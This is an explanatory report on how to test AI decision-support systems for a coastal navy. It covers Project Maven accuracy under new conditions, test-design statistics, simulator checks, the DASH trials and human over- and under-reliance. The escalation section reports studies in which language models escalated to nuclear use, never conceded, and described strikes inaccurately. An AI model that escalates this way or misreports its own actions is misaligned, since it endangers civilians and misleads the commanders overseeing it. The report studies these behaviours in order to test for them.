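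| Satellite navigation | Jamming shifts a reported position by 2 km | The software looks up the wrong building |

The system has to interpret infrastructure such as buildings, roads and ports correctly, and it needs power, data links and satellite navigation to run. A single event can make the infrastructure harder to interpret and cut off data the system needs. If a missile hits the power station that supplies a harbour, for example, the quay lights go out, so night pictures no longer resemble those in the tests. The port's radio receiver also stops, so the system no longer gets the names of arriving ships. Testing dark pictures and missing names separately won't show how the system performs when both happen at once.

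The conditions also need exact values, because "fog" could mean visibility of 4 km or of 200 m. The coastal claim stops at 5 km, so tests at 6 km and 4 km would show whether the navy has set a sensible limit. Patrol crews, forecasters and port engineers can suggest conditions that programmers would miss. Someone should also play the enemy and propose the night of the year with the worst conditions.

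### What happened to Maven outside the desert

Maven's engineers first trained its image models largely on drone video from the Middle East, where US forces were fighting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used the models in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, gives 70% as the success rate of such models in Afghanistan.

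In Ukraine in 2022, the models struggled with snow and couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were useless for assessing damage. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. American staff collected new satellite pictures, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes staff pushing to have this done overnight. The scores then began to recover, though Manson says this took time.

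The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training data emphasised deserts. These figures are now historical, because engineers have had more than two years to retrain and replace the models. It would also be unfair to compare the 30% with the 84%, because cloud obscures the analysts' view too and the summaries give no human score for the same weather. Manson says the Maven team found it hard to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline.

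Older accuracy figures vary widely with the test. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. In an Army test that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2021, algorithms alone scored 44% and humans alone about 85%. Humans who looked at the places the algorithms flagged scored over 95%, and the work took about an hour instead of more than five.

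It is unclear what the 44% measured. The magazine calls it "precision", which normally means the share of detections that are correct. If it were instead the share of targets found, analysts who checked only the algorithms' suggestions could not have reached 95%. Precision doesn't measure how many targets the algorithms missed, so the navy should ask for both numbers, as with its own classifier.

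False detections add up over a large area. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. At that rate, the 700 square kilometres that an analyst in the Army test would otherwise have searched would produce 7,000 false detections. If the area held 100 vehicles and the software found 60 of them, fewer than 1 in 100 detections would be correct. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different years and places, but it shows that the percentage of vehicles found does not measure false detections.

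The newest public information contains few accuracy percentages, so an outsider can't say how well Maven would perform in fog today. Manson reports that the military has collected many pictures of Chinese vessels since 2023 and has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. She says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. She also told Bateman that public debate needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable.

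A correct detection can also lead to a wrong strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. An object-recognition test would have counted "vehicle" as a correct answer. If commanders will treat a detection as a sign of hostile forces, tests also need to include ordinary traffic near a raid.

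### A sensor at a different angle

In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

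The test showed that the program couldn't be trusted with the second sensor, but not why, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once. To separate the causes, testers could use the same sensor to show one missile from above, then several at an oblique angle. The repair depends on the cause, since pictures from more angles won't help if the difficulty is missiles parked close together.

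Public collections of aerial images have a similar weakness. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that one widely used collection, DOTAv2, is concentrated in certain places and periods, so several conditions tend to change together. If all of the navy's snow pictures came from one satellite, for example, a low score on them might be due to the snow or to the satellite. A few snow pictures from a second satellite would do more to help tell these causes apart than hundreds more from the first.

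The effect of camouflage is harder to isolate in a test because the enemy designs it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where the targets are in the open. The navy could cover its own ships with nets for a test, but an enemy who watches the exercise can choose a different net.

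### Satellite-image models in new regions

Recent research on civilian models gives more detail than the military figures, though none of it tested a military decision-support system. *BELDE* (2026) trained models on European images to mark each part of a picture as trees, crops, buildings and so on, and then tried them in two other regions without further training. Every model did worse than it had on European images. The best F1 scores were 58.3% in one region and 66.4% in the other. F1 combines the share of detections that are right, $P$, with the share of real cases found, $R$:

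$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model finds half of the buildings and is right every time it marks one, its F1 is 67%.

Part of the drop may come from a different mix of land. Trees cover 35% of the European images and 59% of those from the lower-scoring region, where grass is also much less common. A model that does badly on trees would score lower overall there even if it recognised each type of land as well as it did in Europe. Testers should therefore publish the score for each type of land, ship or building, along with the overall score.

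Choosing a different model would not have solved the problem. In the lower-scoring region, the best model and a small, efficient one were only about six points apart. *SULAND v2* (2026), which tested detectors of landmines on the ground, found that larger models did not consistently perform better in unfamiliar conditions and that the ranking of the detectors changed. A navy that chose its supplier by test scores from sunny southern ports could end up with the worse classifier for its own coast. There can be many candidates to choose from, and *Point, click, destroy* reports that staff cut more than 1,500 Maven algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

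The size of an object in the picture also matters. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for any object a user names. The best reached an F1 of 0.53 on pictures with clear central objects. Performance dropped on crowded scenes, and again on a collection in which objects were often less than 20 pixels across. A 90-metre landing ship is 180 pixels long if each pixel covers half a metre, but 18 if each covers 5 metres. If the navy loses its best satellite in a crisis and buys coarser pictures, it is using the classifier under a new condition, even if the ship and the weather are the same.

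A new sensor can make a model worse at one task and better at another. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) ran a model on a satellite called Kanyini and compared its performance with that on the kind of images used to prepare it. Cloud detection was substantially worse, while flood detection was slightly better. Both tasks used the same underlying model and satellite, so a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on the other. If the coastal navy's software uses a cloud detector to decide whether a picture is clear enough to classify, a new satellite could make that check less reliable while also making the classifier less accurate.

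To estimate how the classifier will do in an unfamiliar place, engineers have to keep whole places out of its training data. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) does this for models that find shadows in overhead pictures. It provides 4,500 human-checked shadow outlines and specifies which places are for training and which are for testing. With six harbours, the navy could train on five and test on the sixth, repeating this until it had tested on every harbour. If the scores were 96%, 95%, 94%, 93%, 91% and 62%, the average would be 88.5%, but a seventh harbour might be as difficult as the one that scored 62%, so engineers should find out what made that one difficult.

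### How an average hides a failure

Suppose the navy tests a vehicle detector on 1,000 scenes, 900 from a desert and 100 from a snowy region. It gets 95% of the desert scenes right and 45% of the snow scenes:

$$\frac{0.95\times900+0.45\times100}{1000}=\frac{855+45}{1000}=90\%$$

The 90% figure accurately describes the detector's performance on this collection, but on little else. If 80% of the scenes in a winter campaign show snow, and the detector is still right on 95% of scenes without snow and 45% of scenes with it, its overall accuracy will be $0.2\times95\%+0.8\times45\%=55\%$. Commanders who have read only the 90% figure will expect an error in one scene in ten, when the detector will be wrong in almost one in two.

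Testers could avoid this by reporting each condition separately and then weighting the results by the conditions the force expects. They also need enough cases of each condition. With only 100 snow scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% figure runs from about 35% to 55%, so the winter forecast could be off by eight points in either direction even if next winter's snow is like the snow in the test.

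### Covering every pair of conditions

Reporting each condition separately can still miss failures that appear only in combination. The classifier may work in snow and in darkness but fail when it snows at night. If the navy wants to vary four terrains, three kinds of weather, three states of infrastructure and two levels of light, there are $4\times3\times3\times2=72$ combinations. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

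Engineers can reduce the number by requiring only that every pair of values appears in at least one test. Twelve tests are enough for the 72 combinations:

| | Clear | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main port | Normal, day | Navigation jammed, night | Data link down, day |
| Small harbour | Navigation jammed, night | Data link down, day | Normal, night |
| Sandy bay | Data link down, day | Normal, night | Navigation jammed, day |
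| Rocky inlet | Normal, night | Navigation jammed, day | Data link down, night |

Each cell is one test. Any two values from different conditions appear together in at least one cell. Snow and jamming, for example, are both in the sandy bay cell. No smaller plan would work, because there are 12 pairs of terrain and weather and each test can include only one. For ten conditions with three values each, about 15 tests can cover every pair.

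Only 12 tests are needed because they leave out most combinations of three conditions, covering 48 of the 102 possible. No test combines fog, darkness and a broken data link, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. If the navy thinks an enemy would attack in those conditions, it should add that test by hand. It should also remove combinations that can't occur, then check that every remaining pair still appears in at least one test.

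The plan can also easily miss faults that appear only some of the time. Suppose snow at night makes the system mislabel one ship in five. The plan includes snow at night twice, in the small harbour and the rocky inlet. If each test uses one ship, the system has a 64% chance of passing both.

### How many trials it takes to measure reliability

Twelve successes in 12 tests may look impressive, but a system with a 5% failure rate would manage this 54% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5%, the testers need enough trials that a system failing 5% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

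$$(1-0.05)^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.95}\approx58.4$$

This requires 59 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the testers need 93 trials with only that one failure to support the same claim, and they should decide before they start whether they will allow one. A limit of 1%, as in the claim for the coastal classifier, requires 299 trials without an error. Twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

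As in the drift check, the trials have to be independent, so 59 pictures of one ferry on one foggy morning count as little more than one trial. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. If 54 of the 59 trials were in clear weather and 5 in snow, those five successes would rule out only failure rates above 45% in snow.

Running 59 trials for each of the 72 combinations would take 4,248 trials, more than all but a few forces could run in the field. The navy could start with the 12 tests to find serious problems, then spend most of its budget on the conditions in which an error would do the most harm. Testing five combinations 59 times each would take 295 trials. For the remaining combinations, the test report should say that the tests covered each pair of conditions but did not measure the failure rate.

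A demanding test also rejects some good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A navy that can't tolerate the delays caused by such rejections should plan for more trials and permit a few failures. Repeating the 59 trials until the system passes would make the stated confidence meaningless.

### Field trials, recordings, simulations and synthetic images

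| Source of test cases | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Includes the real sensors, crews and data links | Few cases, and nobody can order fog |
| Recorded data | Testers can run the same real cases on every version | Covers only what somebody recorded and labelled |
| Simulation | Can combine rare or dangerous events, such as jamming and a power cut | Leaves out whatever its designers didn't know or think of |
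| Synthetic images | Show ships and weather for which real pictures are scarce | May differ from real pictures in ways that people don't notice |

Field trials are the closest tests to actual use, but one successful demonstration proves little. Browne and Bailey note that a prototype that has worked in a realistic setting can rate highly on the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Testers also have to use their own ships to stand in for the enemy's. Trials are most useful for finding faults in the connections between parts, such as a link that drops half the pictures whenever the patrol boat rolls.

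Reusing recordings is cheaper, but armed forces often fail to keep them. The Maven team found several years of old video that it couldn't connect to current systems. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the US Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Labelling is another obstacle. Military volunteers labelled Maven's early images inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they wrote swear words on them. The US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A navy that wants to test its system in ice next year should therefore start saving and labelling pictures this winter.

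Synthetic images can help where real ones are rare. Photographs of Chinese or Russian missile launchers, for example, are harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. Synthetic images can also show the same ship in the same harbour with only the fog changed, so testers can separate the effect of fog from other factors that vary with it in real collections. However, *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors* warns of a gap between synthetic and real pictures in an existing collection of aircraft images. If engineers train and test the classifier with images from the same generator, the classifier may learn the generator's quirks and score well because the test images contain them too.

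A confidence interval calculated from simulated cases covers only chance variation within the simulation. Simulated cases are easy to run, and 100,000 of them would give a very narrow interval, but it would still leave out the error from simulating fog that is thinner than real fog. Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses to test in the field. If most of the simulated failures happen when the sun is low, the field team should test at dawn.

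### Checking a simulator

The navy has to validate the simulator for a particular use, because one that is good enough to train sailors may be wrong for testing an image model. A simple method is to copy real events and compare the results:

1. Testers choose real pictures with confirmed labels that the simulator's developers have never seen. They spread them over the conditions on the list.
2. Engineers recreate each scene with the same ship, place, sun angle, weather and satellite.
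3. Testers run the classifier on both sets and compare the results in each condition.
4. They decide what the simulator is good for, using limits they set beforehand.

Suppose there are 200 pairs of pictures for each kind of weather:

| Weather | Correct on real pictures | Correct on simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 96% |
| Fog | 70% | 88% |
| Snow | 45% | 80% |

The simulator ranks the conditions correctly, so it can help the navy decide where to test next, but it can't be used to estimate failure rates in bad weather. The classifier's score drops 50 points between clear weather and snow on real pictures, but only 16 on the simulated copies. Perhaps the simulated snow whitens the quay without blurring the ship's edges. The navy can't correct for this difference by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap grows from 1 point to 35 as the weather gets worse, and nobody knows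 how large it would be in a blizzard.

A simulator can also match the classifier's average accuracy on real pictures without reproducing its errors on particular ones. Suppose the classifier gets 70 of 100 real foggy pictures right and 70 of their 100 simulated copies. If the two results agree on only 58 pairs, that is the agreement expected by chance, since $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. The simulator would then not show which real pictures cause errors, and repairs based on its failures might do nothing for real ones.

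Testers should also compare simulated equipment failures with real ones. A programmer may model a broken data link as one that stops delivering reports entirely, after which the display shows a warning. A real link under jamming may deliver some reports ten minutes late and lose others, so the display looks current when it isn't. The navy could jam its own link during an exercise, record when each report arrives and what the screen shows, and check whether the simulator produces the same results.

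Testers should repeat the comparison whenever engineers retrain the classifier. The new version may rely on details the old one ignored, such as the ship's wake, and the simulator may draw those details badly. Testers also need new real pictures each time, because developers who have seen the earlier ones will adjust the simulator to match them.

### When the crisis falls outside every tested condition

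Even a long list of test conditions can omit something that a crisis brings, such as volcanic ash over the coast or a new paint pattern on enemy ships. Kapusta and colleagues accept that testers often can't try every foreseeable condition, and say that one challenge of assurance is making sure a system fails safely when it has to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and prepare those forces to adapt its settings as conditions change. For the coastal navy, this means writing and rehearsing the fallback in advance.

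The software's automatic checks on sun angle and visibility may not detect ash or a new paint scheme, so the watch officer needs a way to declare the whole coast untested. Analysts should then take over labelling for strike options, as they would after a drift alarm. The database and the map may still work, but only if their own tests cover the new situation. If jamming has made positions unreliable, the software could retrieve the entry for the wrong shed, so somebody has to confirm the location another way.

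A classifier that passed in fog by day and in clear weather at night may still do badly in fog at night, because fog and darkness may be much worse together. Failures are a better guide to untested conditions than passes. If the classifier failed in fog by day, there is little reason to rely on it in the same fog after dark.

The navy can also run a quick test on the spot. Suppose patrol boats identify ten ships during the first day, chosen without regard to the classifier's labels, and the navy has decided to withdraw the classifier if it got three or more wrong. If accuracy had dropped from 95% to 45%, as in the snow example, the navy would withdraw the classifier about 97% of the time. If accuracy were still 95%, it would do so by mistake only about 1% of the time. Checking ten ships is therefore enough to justify switching the classifier off, but not to justify using it for strikes, because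 even ten correct labels would rule out only error rates above about 26%.

In the meantime, the classifier might still suggest where analysts should look first, as the algorithms did in the Army's 2021 test. Analysts should also search some randomly chosen areas, for the same reason that patrol boats visit a random sample of unflagged ships.

Switching to human analysts is also risky, because nobody may have tested them in volcanic ash either. If analysts would label 40% of the ships correctly and the classifier 60%, switching off the classifier would make the labels worse. In peacetime tests, the navy can give analysts the same difficult pictures as the classifier, which would provide the baseline that the Maven team lacked. Separate trials are needed to measure how analysts and software perform together. Without any such comparison, the commander has no basis for preferring either set of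 labels and should look for an option that would be acceptable whichever is right, such as placing a patrol boat at the harbour mouth, where it can stop a landing ship and let a ferry pass.

Retraining on pictures of the new conditions may eventually make the system usable again, as it did in Ukraine. The circumstances there were unusually favourable, because a long column of tanks stood on a known road and the Americans retraining the models were not under attack. A navy defending its own coast may not have the pictures or the time, particularly in the first days, when Manson thinks locally adapted algorithms matter most.

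## Testing the advice and its users in simulated crises

Correct labels don't guarantee good advice. Even if the grey ship is correctly labelled as a landing ship, the ranking software could still recommend a plan that the patrol boats lack the fuel for, or one that turns a standoff into a war. Testers have to examine the ranked options separately from the labels, and then find out what officers do with those options.

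### Why a plan is harder to score than a label

The navy can use a port log to check whether a ship was a ferry, but not whether sending a patrol ship was the best option. Even if a suspicious ship turned away, it may have been due to do so anyway, so the navy doesn't know whether the patrol made any difference.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes the same difficulty with advice on whether to go to war. It contrasts such advice with encryption, which has clearly failed if the enemy reads a message and acts on it. People who ask an AI system about starting a war often can't define its task more precisely than giving "the right advice", and nobody can know afterwards what would have happened otherwise.

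The best option also depends on the opponent. Suppose the navy has one patrol ship, and the enemy can land at the small harbour or at a beach further north. With invented figures, the navy's chances of stopping the landing are:

| | Enemy lands at the harbour | Enemy lands at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol ship at the harbour | 90% | 20% |
| Patrol ship at the beach | 30% | 80% |

If the testers' script has the enemy land at the harbour, sending the ship there looks like the right answer. But an enemy who learns that the software always recommends the harbour will choose the beach, and the navy's chance falls to 20%. The navy does better by choosing at random, with a probability $p$ of sending the ship to the harbour that makes both landings equally hard:

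$$90p+30(1-p)=20p+80(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{5}{12}$$

It then has a 55% chance of stopping the landing wherever the enemy goes. This policy gives different answers to the same question on different days, and a test that accepted only "harbour" would mark it wrong more than half the time.

### What testers can measure

Testers can still check particular qualities of the advice:

| Measure | Test on the coastal system | What the test can miss |
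|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Calculate whether the ship has the fuel and time for the plan | A feasible plan may be pointless |
| Legality | Have two military lawyers assess each option separately | Facts that the lawyers didn't have, such as the fish market |
| Missing facts | Put important facts in the sources and see which ones affect the advice | Facts that the testers didn't think of |
| Consistency | Repeat the question, reorder the options and change irrelevant words | Advice that is consistently wrong |
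| Escalation | Record how forceful the top-ranked option is | Whether the force was justified |
| Stated uncertainty | Compare the stated probabilities with what happened | Forecasts about options that nobody tried |

Feasibility is the easiest thing to check automatically. A patrol ship 120 km away with a top speed of 40 km/h can't reach the harbour in two hours, and ordinary software can reject any plan that needs it to. Legality has to be judged by lawyers, who shouldn't know whether staff or software wrote a plan, so testers should first put all the plans into the same format.

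To test for missing facts, testers can write pairs of cases that differ in one detail. If a shed changes from a fuel depot to a fish market, the option to strike it should disappear. If only a ship's hull number changes, the ranking of options should stay the same. The software fails the first test if it still ranks the strike first, even if its summary mentions the fish market.

Judging consistency takes some care because the best policy in the patrol example was to vary the answer deliberately, with a known probability. A language model that changes its recommendation because the testers listed the options in a different order isn't following such a policy.

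For stated uncertainty, testers can use the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the software gave to an event, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the software repeatedly gives a 90% chance that a suspicious ship will turn back when a patrol boat meets it, and 60% of the ships do. Its score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time. Giving 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

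### The DASH trials

The best-known public trials of machine-made plans are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one step of managing an air battle, and military crews then use it in a simulation. In the first trial, in 2025, four companies and an Air Force team built tools to identify possible and permissible actions against a given target, according to Joint Base San Antonio. The Air Force claimed that the tools made the work seven times faster without adding mistakes.

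In the second trial, software and human staff matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

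The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and says the software was as accurate as the human crews. This may be consistent with the general's remarks if the crews also made many mistakes. Henley adds that changing one algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, but this is a projection, not a test result. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, an officer would face about 90 invalid options per problem.

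The speed figures vary as well. Breaking Defense calculates that the software produced plans 400 times as fast as people, while DefenseScoop quotes an official figure of 16 times. A commander would also want to know how long it takes to find a plan that works. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the 10 machine-made plans, checking takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three plans of their own. The staff's plans need checking too, but the people who wrote them have already thought about them.

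The third trial, in September 2025, had much better results. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

That comparison favours the software in several ways. The 97% comes from the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48% describes human crews in general. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting navy vessel, and put them under stress. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that both sides got about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand. The company behind the best tool had put all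 of this data into a form its software could read. In a real crisis, reports arrive while the crew is working, and somebody would have to do this preparation under pressure. The officer in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is also weak evidence that developers had fixed the error with clouds. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added events such as airfield closures by hand.

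In May 2026 the Air Force joined three kinds of tool into one chain. The first worked out what could be done about a target, the second chose the means, and the third built the full plan. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes operators acting as evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. A chain like this needs to be tested as a whole, because if each of the three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73% of the time.

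DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team at first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later could do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, so the tool may not explain all of the improvement. The Air Force was still analysing the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a later trial that measured the operators' workload. A lower workload is useful if operators spend the spare time checking the plans, but the tests have to measure separately whether they do.

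### Escalation by language models

A plan can be feasible and still make a crisis worse. Rivera and colleagues studied this in 2024 with models that are now obsolete. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), copies of each model played eight countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

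In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The models tested are also outdated now, but the comparison with experts is still a good design because without it testers can't tell whether a forceful answer is unusual.

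Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. It could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They varied the country and the wording, gave each model every prompt five times with the options shuffled each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

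Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also advised against any escalation most often. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers say their test can't show whether such differences are strategically justified.

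All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. If a model gave its most common answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would agree at this rate, but at least four would agree on about 83% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so the models' answers must have been fairly consistent on some prompts and close to evenly split on others. A navy could run its own software repeatedly to find the crises in which the answers are closely split, and show the commander that split instead of a single ranking.

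In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play whole crises against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions between surrender and all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

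At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. Its median peak escalation was nuclear posturing in games without a deadline and above the threat of a strategic nuclear strike in games with one. It also described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", so testers should grade the action a model recommends rather than its description of it.

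Repetition partly explains why 95% is so much higher than 1.9%. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played rivals that reacted to each other, and some were instructed to press their advantage because the opportunity might not return. The two studies also used different versions of Claude and Gemini. A test made up of single questions can therefore make an adviser look safer than it would be over a long crisis.

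Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. The coastal navy could run a cleaner test by changing only one sentence in the ranking software's input, the warning in the harbour summary that the ship may sail within hours. Testers could give the software the same case with "within hours", with "within days" and with no time stated. If the software ranks the strike first only when time is short, the commander needs to know how solid the evidence for the deadline is.

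### What a simulated crisis can show about a real one

If the software recommends bombing a fish market in one simulated crisis, testers know it can make this mistake. But even a thousand simulated crises without such a mistake wouldn't show the error rate in real crises, just as tests in simulated fog didn't show the classifier's error rate in real fog.

The opponent is the hardest part to simulate. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to the use of nuclear weapons and ended after 19 turns. A navy that tested its AI adviser only against a copy of the same system might conclude that the adviser was harmless.

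The Air Force wants AI agents to play both sides in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes the service's director of studies, Eliahu Niewood, as saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". Niewood hopes that simulating the personalities of commanders and operators will help. These simulated personalities may make wargames more varied, but someone still has to check that real commanders behave the same way, and there may be little evidence to check against. China, for instance, hasn't recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe.

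Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, except those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Commanders still receive them as an aid to thinking. Payne likewise argues that games between AI models are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate the games against what they know about human reasoning. He suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that language models may not have inherited this restraint.

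Some results from simulated crises carry over to real ones better than others. If the software fails to account for a patrol ship's need for fuel in a simulation, it will probably do the same in a real crisis. If it tends to leave out the dates of database entries, that should also carry over, at least while the software version and the sources stay the same. Its forecast that an enemy will back down is much weaker evidence of what a real enemy would do, even if simulated enemies backed down every time.

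### When people follow the advice too much or too little

A good AI adviser can still lead to bad decisions if people use it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Some Central Command staff seem to have shown a form of it before Minab, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone describes a test of AI assistants in fighter jets in which a pilot switched his off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

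Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is one of the main experiments on trusting AI advice too little or too much. They asked members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers worse judges of the software. But the participants weren't military crews in a crisis, so a navy can't assume that its officers would follow the same pattern.

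Trust is a poor measure of success. A lieutenant in the third DASH trial said her trust grew as she worked with the tools, although she rated some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". That may be the right attitude if she could tell which parts to redo, but a questionnaire about trust wouldn't distinguish her from an officer who had stopped checking the plans.

Testers should instead measure how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice and decide correctly. If the software is right 90% of the time, and these shares are $a$ and $c$, the share of correct decisions is

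$$0.9a+0.1c$$

Suppose 90% of a system's advice is correct. A crew that accepts 98% of the correct advice but catches only 20% of the errors gets about 90% of its decisions right. If training makes the crew more suspicious, so that it accepts 85% of the correct advice and catches 60% of the errors, it gets only 82.5% right. The training might still be worthwhile for strikes, where following one wrong recommendation could kill many people, but it would not be worthwhile for routine patrols.

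Changes to the display can also backfire. Explanations, for example, made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The navy should therefore test a new display with crews before assuming it will make them more careful.

### An exercise for the coastal navy

The second DASH trial compared crews with and without the software, and the coastal navy could do the same with faults added. Suppose it has 60 crews of two officers and assigns them at random to three groups of 20:

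- The control group gets the satellite pictures, port notices, database and radio messages, but no classifier, summaries or ranked options.
- The second group gets the same sources and the coastal system with its current display.
- The third group gets the system with a new display, which shows when someone last confirmed each fact and when the latest picture arrived.

Each crew handles four simulated crises of half an hour, in different harbours and in varying order:

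| Crisis | What the organisers insert | How a crew could find out |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A forged port notice says a tanker will deliver fuel to the shed | The notice has no valid signature, and the harbour master denies it by phone |
| Outdated record | The database calls the shed a military fuel depot, but it is now a fish market | The entry is three years old, and the town's website gives the market's opening hours |
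| Lost satellite link | The picture freezes after 10 minutes, and the ship sails five minutes later | The picture's time stamp stops changing, and a patrol boat's radar shows the ship moving |
| No fault | Nothing; a real landing ship is preparing to sail | There is nothing to find |

All crews must be able to get the evidence in the last column, or the results would depend on luck. The crisis without a fault tests for excessive suspicion, because a crew that doubts everything would do well in the other three crises but let the landing ship escape in this one.

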